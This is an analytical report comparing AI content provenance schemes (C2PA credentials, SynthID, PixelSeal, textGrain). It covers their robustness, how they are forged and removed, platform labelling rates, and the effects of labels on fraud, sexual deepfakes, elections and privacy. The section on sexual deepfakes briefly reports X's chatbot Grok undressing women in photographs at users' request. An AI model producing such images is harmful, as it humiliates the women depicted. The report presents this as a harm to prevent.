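Suppose fakes would cause $10 million of harm if none were caught, and the better mark catches 90% of them instead of 60%. The better mark would then prevent an extra $3 million of harm, but a company that bears 2% of the harm would pay at most $60,000 more for it.

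Visible quality can push companies towards weaker watermarks, because a customer comparing two pictures on a screen would see the improvement but not the loss of robustness. When Kazempourradi and colleagues halved the strength of PixelSeal from its default, the visible difference from the original picture fell by almost half on their main measure. But the share of pictures with every watermark bit intact after JPEG compression fell from 77% to 2%. Almost all the pictures still passed the looser test against a known string, so the weaker setting still has some use.

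Licensing also affects which schemes businesses can adopt. The benchmark's best image fingerprint recognised 75.5% of altered copies, but its makers had trained it on data restricted to non-commercial use. The best one that a business could freely adopt recognised 65.0%.

Some users adopt a provenance scheme because a customer or government requires it, rather than for its security. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a filmmaker uses C2PA-enabled software because her distributors require it. She entered her name and email address when she installed it, and those details could expose her if she later sends footage to reporters anonymously. Masnick also says EU rules forced Anthropic to add its text watermark.

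The strongest reason to expect quality to affect adoption is that the main adopters are AI companies with their own researchers. OpenAI could test SynthID privately before adopting it, and it says it compared several text watermarks before choosing its own. Such companies are unlikely to accept a watermark that ordinary compression destroys, but they may well accept one that a determined attacker can remove, since the attacker could switch to an unmarked generator anyway.

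### The security analysis of C2PA

C2PA had wide support before anyone outside the coalition had examined its security thoroughly. NSA (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and Australian partners, presented Content Credentials as a way to establish where media came from. More than a year later, in April 2026, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* reported the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. Most of its authors work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one works at the NSA.

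The team studied version 2.2 of the specification, several checking tools and an early version of the conformance programme. It also used formal methods, in which software works through the possible exchanges between participants in a protocol to find any that break its security goals. According to the team, C2PA makes only two security promises, and a trustworthy system would need three more:

| Security goal | Promised by C2PA | What the team found |
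|---|---|---|
| Detect tampering with the manifest | Yes | Certified tools may accept a signature made with a key known to be compromised |
| Detect changes to the parts of the file that the hash covers | Yes | The same weakness applies |
| Detect any change to the file | No | A certified tool displayed a false location that the team had put in a Pixel 10 Pro photograph |
| Signer and checking tool agree on the time of signing | No | The team replaced a timestamp and the tool showed the new date without a warning |
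| Certified tools agree with each other | No | Two tools gave opposite verdicts on the same file |

Both broken promises depend on the attacker having a compromised key. The analysis didn't break the underlying cryptography or show that someone could secretly change the protected pixels of a properly signed picture. In a February talk announced by UMBC, the same team reached a milder conclusion, that C2PA does make tampering with its statements evident but that this goal is too limited. The April verdict is harsher because it counts the handling of compromised keys. That seems fair, since signers do lose control of their keys or let their devices sign the wrong thing.

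A week after Nikon added Content Credentials to the Z6 III, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the camera could sign a photograph it should have rejected. The photographer Adam Horshack then got the camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the certificate, but months later Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid. Another certified tool reported it as invalid, and neither tool mentioned the revocation. C2PA makes revocation checks optional for privacy reasons, because asking a certificate issuer about a picture can reveal who is looking at it. One team argues that downloading a list of revoked certificates would protect privacy better, but the specification forbids that method.

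A better security rating didn't prevent the same kind of failure. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) published an AI-generated image that the public Content Credentials site identified as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel Camera app, which holds the highest security level C2PA currently defines. He also got YouTube to falsely label a video as captured with a camera. He had reported the weaknesses at least 90 days earlier, and argues that Google can't realistically fix them all in phones people already own. This weakens the view in Microsoft's report that current phones are much easier to secure than personal computers.

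False claims that an image came from a camera are especially damaging to Google's plan for the Pixel. Google wants to classify media by whether it has verifiable proof of how it was made, rather than by whether it is AI. A fake with a valid Pixel signature counts as having that proof, so it looks more trustworthy than a genuine, unsigned photo from an older phone.

C2PA has fixed some of the problems. Version 2.3 of the specification and the Pixel 10 Pro include some of the team's suggestions, but version 2.4, dated April 2026, addressed none of the remaining ones. C2PA also acknowledges in its security notes that the standard offers no protection against someone removing a manifest completely, a limit that the analysis took for granted.

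The analysis didn't noticeably slow adoption. TikTok joined the steering committee in July, and Sood (2026), in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*, reported in September that Android users could view Content Credentials in Google's messaging app. Google had been preparing that feature for months, so its release is only weak evidence that companies ignored the findings. But if robustness strongly influenced adoption, at least one large company would probably have publicly delayed its plans.

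### Survival of ordinary processing

The October benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues is the best recent comparison of open watermarks. The team works for Original Pictures Technologies, which has an interest in provenance services, but others can repeat the work because it used public media and recorded the exact versions of files and models. The benchmark tested 12 watermarking methods in 39 configurations against 32 routine changes, such as compression and resizing. Of the 25 image configurations, 18 met its entry standard, which required an open licence, at least 95% of the bits intact after JPEG compression, and acceptable evidence on false positives.

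Good average results can hide serious failures. In tests, two versions of Meta's AudioSeal both kept about 99.7% of their watermark bits after MP3 compression. At roughly the sound quality of an old telephone line, the standard version still kept 99.9%, but the version for live audio did no better than chance. A company that tested only music files could easily choose the version that fails on phone calls, where a cloned voice could do the most harm.

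Video watermarks had a similar problem. At their default strength, both leading watermarks passed on average, but each fell below the 95% standard on one of the six test clips. Doubling the strength fixed this for both, but it lowered PixelSeal's score on a standard measure of picture quality from 95.5 to 86.0 out of 100. Raising the strength much further made the other watermark, Video Seal, less robust and more visible. Six clips are too few to rank the two methods reliably.

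A watermark and fingerprints together recovered only 69% of the altered image copies. The two can also interfere with each other. Adding a watermark changed 62% of images so much that they no longer matched their originals under ISCC, an ISO-standard fingerprint. ISCC is one of 53 methods on C2PA's list of approved soft bindings, but C2PA sets no performance threshold for them, so being listed is poor evidence that a method works well.

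There is much less independent evidence on the most widely used schemes, which the benchmark didn't include. For text, Nemecek and colleagues could test only the public version of SynthID-Text. In OpenAI's own tests of textGrain, detection dropped to 17% after a quarter of the words had changed. The only results on how well SynthID's image watermark survives ordinary processing are Google's own.

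How robust a mark needs to be depends on its use. A weak detector can be good enough for the collection-wide estimates that Susser and colleagues favour. If it flags 40% of marked passages and almost never flags unmarked ones, a publisher can divide the number of flagged passages by 0.4 to estimate how many are marked. The same detector would be nearly useless to someone asking whether a particular letter came from a chatbot.

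### Resistance to removal and forgery

Surviving compression is weak evidence that a watermark will resist an attacker, because compression isn't aimed at the watermark. In a public contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine learning conference, the winning team, Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, removed 95.7% of the watermarks with almost no loss of picture quality. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite a mathematical proof that one class of attack can remove invisible watermarks that work through small changes to pixels. A better watermark may make removal harder, but it probably can't stop a well-equipped attacker.

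SynthID does not appear to be an exception. Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo reported in 2025 that their removal tool defeated SynthID's detector on about 79% of images. Google disputed that figure, and outsiders have trouble settling the disagreement because Google keeps the image watermark's networks private.

Audio watermarks have a similar record. Wen, Innuganti and colleagues tested nine of them in *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (2025), and none withstood every kind of distortion they tried.

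Forgery has had less attention than removal, although a forged AI mark could discredit a real photograph. In the table, "no independent test" means no outside team appears to have published one.

| Scheme | Adoption | Ordinary processing | Removal and forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA manifests | The main standard for signed metadata | Many uploads and all tested FFmpeg conversions remove them | Very easy to remove; forgeries shown on Nikon and Pixel cameras |
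| SynthID for images | Part of the 180 billion images and videos Google reports | Google's own results only | One removal test, disputed by Google; no independent forgery test |
| SynthID for audio | 240,000 years of sound, by Google's count | No independent test | No independent test |
| SynthID-Text | Google and Anthropic | Public version weak on short passages; no independent test of Claude's | Editing weakens it quickly; no independent forgery test of the deployed versions |
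| textGrain | Some ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU | OpenAI's own results only | No independent test |
| PixelSeal | Open to all; scale of use unknown | Strong in the October benchmark | That benchmark tested no deliberate attacks on watermarks |
| Apple Reference Image | iPhone 18 Pro models only | Apple's description only | No independent test |
| China's metadata labels | Required by law in China | About as easy to lose as a manifest | Easy to remove and forge |

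The table shows no sign that the most robust schemes are the most widely used. China's metadata record is among the weakest, yet the law requires it. But the table's gaps are too large to support the claim that adoption favours weak schemes. SynthID might be the best image watermark available, and keeping its networks private may protect it from forgery. Google could check how good it is by letting an independent laboratory test it against PixelSeal on the same pictures, without sharing SynthID's code.

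### Three earlier security standards

The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI) shows that powerful backers can fail. Record companies and electronics manufacturers launched it in late 1998 to stop music piracy, and about 200 companies eventually joined. They planned to hide watermarks in recordings and have portable players refuse pirated copies. In September 2000, SDMI invited the public to attack four candidate watermarks, without explaining how any of them worked. A team from Princeton, Rice University and Xerox reported that it had defeated all four within the three-week contest.

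SDMI disputed the extent of the damage, and the record industry's trade association warned the researchers that publishing could break the law. The researchers withdrew their paper from one conference in April 2001 and presented it at another that August. By then SDMI had announced that its members couldn't agree on a technology, and it soon became inactive.

The record companies would have lost sales if the watermarks failed, so they had a reason to test them before relying on them. SDMI collapsed partly because the watermarks were broken, but also because MP3 players without any watermark check were already selling well and electronics companies had little to gain from restricting their customers. An earlier watermark that SDMI chose in 1999 still reached DVD-Audio discs, so the organisation didn't consistently reject weak or unproven technology.

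WEP, the original encryption for Wi-Fi, had the opposite fate. It became part of the Wi-Fi standard in 1997 after little outside review. WEP combined the network's password with a 24-bit number for each packet of data, and using the same number twice could expose information. With N possible numbers chosen at random, the chance of a repeat among n packets is roughly:

1 − e^(−n² / 2N)

WEP, Wi-Fi's original encryption, relied on 2²⁴, or about 17 million, initialization vectors to keep packets from being encrypted with the same keystream. If the vectors are chosen at random, the chance of a repeat reaches 50% after about 4,800 packets, which a busy network can send in seconds. Researchers had published this weakness and worse ones by August 2001. Wi-Fi kept spreading because buyers could see that a laptop connected without a cable, but not how easily a stranger could read its traffic.

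An interim replacement, WPA, arrived in 2003 and could run on much existing equipment after a software update. The stronger WPA2 followed in 2004 and became mandatory for newly certified products in 2006. Many owners didn't upgrade. Starting in 2005, thieves broke into the American retailer TJX's systems through a shop's WEP-protected network and eventually took at least 45.7 million card numbers. The payment card industry didn't ban WEP completely until mid-2010, nearly nine years after researchers showed it was broken.

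The contest that chose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is the best example of quality deciding the result. In 1997 the US standards agency NIST asked for designs to replace an ageing government cipher, and it accepted 15 the next year. Cryptographers broke Deutsche Telekom's entry at the conference where its designers presented it. IBM and RSA Laboratories, two of the best-known names in the field, each had a design among the five finalists. In October 2000 NIST nevertheless chose Rijndael, a cipher by two Belgian researchers, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen.

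Ordinary buyers can't judge a cipher any better than they can judge a watermark, but NIST judged the ciphers for them, and the US government planned to use the winner itself. Every design was public, and researchers could build a reputation by breaking one, so each team had expert rivals looking for its mistakes. NIST had no entry of its own. It chose the winner before anyone had deployed the new standard, so a company couldn't win by pointing to its existing customers.

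Even so, the most cautious design lost. NIST judged that another finalist, Serpent, had a larger safety margin than Rijndael, but Serpent was slower in software. Rijndael was secure enough and ran well on everything from smart cards to large computers. NIST ran a good process, in which designs had to be secure to qualify and were then chosen for convenience.

A similar contest for watermarks would be useful but harder to run. A cipher can be published safely as long as each user's key stays secret, but publishing a watermark's trained encoder helps forgers. The organisers would therefore need to test private versions in a laboratory, and to report false positives and successful forgeries as well as survival rates. They might find that no entry resists deliberate removal, which would still be useful because regulators could then stop assuming that companies can make watermarks resist removal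 by trying harder.

### Whether a weak standard can be repaired later

Supporters of a widely adopted standard can reply that it doesn't need to be strong at the start. The first public version of HTTPS's encryption had serious flaws, and later versions fixed them without losing the websites and browsers that already used it. On this view, C2PA's membership matters more than a flawless specification, because the coalition can improve the specification later.

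The argument works well for checking tools. TheDropTimes' *Drupal Content Credentials Alpha 2 Tightens C2PA Verification but Leaves Trust Gaps* (2026) reported on a November update to a C2PA tool for Drupal, a program for running websites. The update fixed several errors that could cause wrong verdicts, though others remain. A repaired tool can also check old pictures more accurately, provided the evidence is still in the file. If every tool started checking for revoked certificates now, people could recognise Nikon's compromised signatures from last year.

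Upgrading later works less well for the marks themselves. After a Wi-Fi network upgrades, the next connection gets the new protection, but a picture keeps the mark it was made with. The owner of an archive can sign its own files again, but not the copies that other people have downloaded. As one example of files that stop validating with age, the UMBC team cites an image from an Arizona government pilot that passed the checks in January 2025 and failed them a year later. American election records must be kept longer than that, for 22 months.

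Watermarks leave the largest backlog of content marked with an outdated version. If Google discovered a serious weakness in SynthID and took two years to replace the watermark, roughly 416 billion more images and videos would carry the weak version, at the current rate of 570 million a day. Google could re-mark only the copies it still held.

That backlog matters less than its size suggests if the concern is people removing the marks. People mostly share recent pictures, and someone planning a new deception would usually generate a new image, which would carry the stronger mark. Within a few months of an upgrade, most newly made AI images in people's feeds could be better protected.

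Forgery is much harder to repair. If someone learns to put the old SynthID mark on real photographs, a new watermark doesn't help while detectors still accept the old one. But if Google stops accepting the old mark, it can no longer identify billions of AI images that were correctly marked. The EU's code also requires replacement detectors to keep reading old marks. A detector could report that a mark is an old version, but the viewer would still need independent evidence of when the picture first appeared to know whether to trust the mark.

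Camera signatures fall between the two. A manufacturer can revoke a compromised key, but this also casts doubt on genuine photographs signed with it unless a trusted timestamp shows that they came first. C2PA's timestamps can be replaced, which makes that defence unreliable. If Buchanan is right about the hardware, a full repair also has to wait for people to buy new phones. According to DIYPhotography's *What is Content Authenticity in photos, and why does it matter?*, the security company ElcomSoft broke Canon's and Nikon's earlier photo-signing systems in 2010 and 2011.

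Companies can therefore reasonably adopt a mark now if they expect to make it harder to remove later, but they should test how well it resists forgery before they put it on billions of files.

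## How much the choice of standard matters for safety

A mark prevents a deception only if an AI company adds it, it survives until a platform or viewer checks it, and the viewer learns the result and acts on it.

An invented example shows how these steps combine. Suppose 60% of AI images start out with a mark, 90% of the marks survive until someone could check them, and platforms check and display 30% of the survivors. If every image has the same number of viewers, then:

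share of viewers who learn that an image is AI-made = 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 16%

| Change to the example | Share of viewers who learn |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Survival rises from 90% to 99% | 18% |
| Every AI image starts out with a mark | 27% |
| Platforms display twice as many marks | 32% |

Replacing a good watermark with a nearly perfect one helps very little here, because survival has less room to improve than the other factors. Robustness matters much more when the alternative is metadata that platforms strip. If only 10% of marks survived, about 2% of viewers would learn that the image was AI-made. Switching to a mark with 90% survival would multiply that share by nine.

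The choice of standard can also affect whether platforms display provenance information, since a platform has more reason to build a check that works for twenty generators than one that works for a single generator.

### Whether platforms keep and display marks

For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Washington Post reporters posted an OpenAI Sora video, with its Content Credentials intact, to eight platforms. All eight stripped the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real, and only in a description that viewers had to open.

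Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test that October. It published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of C2PA's leading figures, replied that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

The results had improved by March 2026, though not everywhere. In Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the test content, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models.

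*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise in September with 17 files from ten AI tools. Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%). Instagram labelled 14 of 17, including every file from Meta, Google and OpenAI, the three companies whose tools Indicator had used. That is a large improvement in six months, although the researchers posted from one account on one day.

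Grouping their results by the marks each tool adds gives some evidence on whether the choice of standard matters:

| Marks the tool adds | Uploads | Labelled by the platform |
|---|---|---|
| C2PA manifest and SynthID | 17 | 13 (76%) |
| C2PA manifest without SynthID | 21 | 15 (71%) |
| Neither | 21 | 8 (38%) |

Platforms labelled files with a C2PA manifest about twice as often as files without one, while SynthID made little difference to labelling. The study covered only ten tools, so the gap could partly reflect which companies' products the platforms know best. SynthID was more useful after upload. When the researchers downloaded their posts, most of the original marks were gone, but Google's and OpenAI's checkers could still find their own.

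Nobody tried to hide anything in these uploads. Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined 400 public posts found through searches on risky subjects such as war and floods, and judged 43 of them to be deepfakes. Only 14 of the 43, or 33%, had a platform label. With so few posts, the true share could plausibly be from 20% to 47%, but it is probably lower than in the upload test. Deepfakes across the study's whole annotated sample had a median of 160,000 views.

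Some labels are also easy to miss. On Instagram, 40% of the AI labels in the study's larger collection appeared only in the post's description.

People trying to check whether content is AI-generated have also had trouble. In August, Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reported that seven of 13 large providers appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Of the detectors that were available, only one recognised all the test images from its own company's generator.

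Platforms are still changing how they label AI content. In November, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that X was testing automatic tagging of AI posts. In December, Hutchinson's *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* reported that Instagram was making creators more responsible for labeling, an approach that is least likely to work on people who mean to deceive.

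### What a label changes

In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans posts with misleading AI images in two experiments. In the first, an "AI-Generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, roughly enough to move an average viewer from the 50th to the 44th percentile of belief. The label had no clear effect on whether people said they would share the post.

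Stronger wording worked better. In the second experiment, a label saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. But neither a manifest nor a watermark shows whether a picture is misleading, so the platform has to judge that separately. Meta's Oversight Board (2026), which reviews the company's moderation decisions, found that Meta should have given one deceptive post a "High Risk AI" label.

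*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested the side effects of labeling AI images by pairing true and false claims with real and AI-generated images. The 1,354 participants, from the EU and the United States, correctly rejected false claims with AI images 82.1% of the time without labels and 84.9% with them. Labels also made participants less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images. Many participants seem to have treated the label as a judgment of whether the claim was true, although it only described how the image was made.

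*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports a much larger effect from a blunt warning. Participants watched a deepfake of a fictional official admitting to taking a bribe. Without a warning, 32 of 37 people (86%) judged him guilty because of the video. Among those warned beforehand that it was a deepfake, 16 of 34 (47%) did. Many who accepted that the video was fake still relied on what it showed. Some may have treated the confession as part of the experiment's fictional story, so the study could exaggerate how much a known fake influences people.

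These two studies give a rough range for the last step in the chain. The small label changed the answer for about 3 viewers in 100 and the blunt warning for about 39. If 16% of viewers see a label, the share of all viewers who are deceived falls by:

0.16 × 2.8 = 0.4 percentage points, or 0.16 × 39 = 6 percentage points

Doubling how often labels are displayed would double both figures. Raising the watermark survival rate from 90% to 99% would increase them by only a tenth, so the label's wording and placement probably matter more than small differences between watermarks.

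### What a missing mark means

Most pictures have no provenance mark, so viewers also need to know what to conclude when a tool finds nothing. Suppose a share a of the images they see are AI-made, a share m of those carry a mark that the tool can detect, and the tool wrongly reports a mark on a share f of the others. Bayes' rule gives:

chance of AI when there is no mark = a(1 − m) / [a(1 − m) + (1 − a)(1 − f)]

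With 30% of images AI-made and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the results are:

| AI images with detectable marks | Chance of AI if the tool finds a mark | Chance of AI if it finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 99.7% | 11% |
| 10% | 97.7% | 28% |

A mark is strong evidence in both cases. A missing mark is useful only when coverage is high, since at 10% coverage it barely lowers the original 30% chance that the picture is AI-generated. Even after marks become common, the lower row applies better to suspicious pictures, because someone who wants to deceive is much more likely to remove the mark or use a tool that doesn't add one.

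*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 participants, in which partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that when some images in a set had AI labels, participants became more likely to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs. Even a labelling system that works correctly could therefore make people more likely to believe a false caption on an old photograph.

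A general warning to watch for fakes isn't a good substitute for provenance information. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, researchers told participants to expect at least one deepfake in a set of five videos. Only 21.6% picked out the single fake, and nearly half suspected more than one video.

### Fraud and impersonation

Marks are least likely to help with live calls. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video meeting in which the other participants were deepfakes. The employee had no file to upload to a detector. Meeting software could in principle check the video for a watermark, but the fraudsters would then use a generator that didn't add one. Calling a colleague back on a known number would have been a better defence under any standard.

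Cloned voices on the phone raise the same difficulty, and the call's low sound quality can also destroy a watermark. The person being scammed may have only a few minutes to decide whether a relative really needs money.

Fraudulent advertisements are a better target, because the platform receives the file before the public sees it and usually knows who is paying. The platform could reject an advertisement that uses a celebrity's face and carries an AI mark unless the advertiser shows it has permission. It would still need other checks for unmarked fakes. A common standard could prevent some losses to fraud, though proof of the advertiser's identity would probably prevent more.

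### Sexual deepfakes

A sexual deepfake can humiliate its victim even when every viewer knows that it is fake. In January 2026, users of X had its chatbot, Grok, undress women in photographs, often in public replies where anyone could see that AI had made the pictures. A perfect watermark would have added almost nothing, while preventing Grok from making the pictures would have helped far more.

Fingerprints are more useful than AI marks for stopping copies. StopNCII, a service run by a British charity, lets a victim compute a fingerprint of an intimate picture on their own device and share only the fingerprint with participating platforms. The platforms can then block matching uploads, whether the picture is real or synthetic.

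An AI mark could help an investigator identify the company whose generator made a picture, and the company might have records of the account that requested it. The risk of being traced could deter misuse by people who use mainstream services under their own names. But the makers of apps designed to create fake nude images of people have no reason to add such a mark.

The choice between C2PA and SynthID matters very little to most victims of sexual deepfakes. They need generators that refuse to make the images and platforms that remove them quickly.

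### Election deception

AI marks have a better chance of helping with political fakes. These often need a large public audience, so they pass through platforms that can check every upload automatically. Reading a mark takes moments, while a fact-checker may need hours, and by then a fake posted the day before a vote may already have influenced voters.

Few deepfakes on risky subjects are labelled, which suggests that this advantage is still mostly unrealised. The posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues examined included fabricated war footage and many AI depictions of politicians. A common standard would make it easier to label content from cooperative generators. Some of that content starts as satire or a joke and misleads people only after others repost it, so its creator had no reason to remove the mark.

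A campaign or foreign government planning a deception can avoid marks altogether, or use a real picture with a false caption, as people did long before generative AI. Labels will probably reduce accidental deception much more than organised deception. A plain "AI-generated" label may not do much to stop people sharing a political fake they like.

### False denial of real footage

Convincing fakes make it easier to dismiss real evidence as AI-generated, a problem researchers call the "liar's dividend". The Star's *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) describes an image of a charred body from the start of the war between Israel and Hamas. Some observers called it an AI fake, and by the time several experts judged it probably real, the doubts had spread widely.

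Forensic detection can make disputes over whether a photograph is real worse. In spring 2026, NewsGuard ran 15 authentic photographs related to the US-Iran war through five detectors. Two tools got every photograph right, but one wrongly labeled six as AI-generated and another wrongly labeled three. Someone who wants to discredit a photograph can try several tools and publish the most convenient result.

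Clark and Lewandowsky also told some participants that a real video was a deepfake. In the bribery experiment, the share who judged the official guilty because of the video fell from 90% to 66%. In a later experiment with a different story, it fell only from 83% to 79%. The groups had 38 to 60 people, so neither result is precise, but a false accusation seems able to weaken good evidence without destroying it.

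Capture signing is most useful here because the person who wants to be believed adds the mark, so it doesn't depend on a deceiver's cooperation. Gregory says his group began working on trustworthy capture tools about fifteen years ago, in response to claims that real footage from places such as Syria was false. The people who check such footage are often journalists, investigators or courts, who will go to some trouble to verify a signature even if a social network never displays it.

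The choice of standard matters more for this harm than for the other three. A witness needs a scheme that works on their phone, protects their identity and produces a signature that a distant newsroom can read. Apple's Reference Image protects privacy well but covers few phones, while C2PA works on devices from more manufacturers, but some of its camera signatures have been forged. A signature also won't persuade everyone. None of the experiments described above tested whether showing people a valid signature restores their belief in a video that someone has called fake.

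### Honest users and determined deceivers

The best argument for a common standard is that honest people could easily prove where their material came from if most cameras, editing programs and publishers used the same kind of signature. This would be useful even if the standard didn't stop determined deceivers. A signature also identifies a company that others can hold responsible for a false statement.

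Common marks also make platforms more accountable. Rijsbosch and colleagues could show that platforms were missing marks because free tools had already found machine-readable signals in 15 of the 17 test files. A platform can't easily claim that it had no way of knowing those files were marked. If only a mark's owner could read it, outsiders would find it much harder to tell a careless platform from one that lacked access.

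Sceptics reply that the people who cause the most harm will use unmarked tools whichever standard wins. That is probably true of organised fraud and propaganda, and it means that overall coverage can give a false sense of safety. Suppose ordinary users make 95% of AI images and 70% of theirs carry detectable marks, while determined deceivers make the other 5% and mark only 10%. Suppose also that the deceivers' images cause 80% of the harm:

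coverage of images = 0.95 × 70% + 0.05 × 10% = 67%

coverage of harm = 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 10% = 22%

Both sides can therefore be right. The common standard in this example would cover two-thirds of AI images but only a fifth of the harm, though no platform could otherwise identify that fifth so cheaply. If the deceivers caused only 20% of the harm, the standard would cover 58% of it. The disagreement thus depends heavily on how much deception is casual, which nobody has measured well.

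### Harms the standards can cause

A provenance record can expose the person who made a picture. In a hypothetical WITNESS scenario that Masnick retells, a filmmaker's software attaches her account details to every exported file by default, and the setting that turns this off is in an advanced menu she has never opened. WITNESS also warns that someone could track a photographer by combining times, places and device identifiers from months of published work. A government could require journalists to register their identity before publishing signed work, and C2PA's specification would need no change to allow it.

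The World Privacy Forum, a non-profit, warned that platforms could penalise the work of small outlets that don't get onto a trust list, according to *Big Tech's standard for fighting AI fakes puts privacy on the line* (Goldman, 2025). Independent creators who leave credentials off to protect themselves could also look less trustworthy.

Better defaults would prevent much of this. Apple's and Google's phones already sign photographs without naming the owner. Governments and buyers that require Content Credentials could also require software to leave out personal details unless the user adds them.

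Forged marks become more dangerous as a standard succeeds. A fake with a valid camera signature fools few people when few check Content Credentials, but it could be very persuasive if newsrooms and courts came to rely on them. A photographer whose real picture carried a forged AI mark might also have nowhere to complain. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, with an appeal process for human-made work wrongly labelled as AI.

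Accurate marks can also hurt people who use AI for ordinary help. Masnick worries about writers working in a second language and some disabled writers, because a simple "AI" result barely distinguishes their use of a chatbot from an attempt to deceive. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 preregistered experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing AI use reduced trust. One reason may be that people assume AI did all the work, as *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024) found for news headlines.

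Unlike a text watermark, a C2PA manifest can record that AI only corrected the spelling. This helps only if the manifest stays with the text and readers look at the details.

Finally, everyone who relies on the same scheme is exposed to the same failure. Suppose each scheme has a 10% chance of a serious break in a given year. With one scheme, there is a 10% chance that every mark becomes unreliable at once. With four schemes that fail independently, the chance of losing all four is only 0.01%. But the chance that at least one breaks is much higher:

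1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%

Having several schemes makes it less likely that a file will lose all its marks, but it also gives forgers more targets, because a forger needs only one broken scheme that people still trust. Combining a signature with a watermark helps protect against removal, because the two usually fail for different reasons. It protects less against forgery if a checking tool accepts either one alone. A newsroom with an important picture should therefore treat a valid mark as one piece of evidence and still check with the photographer.
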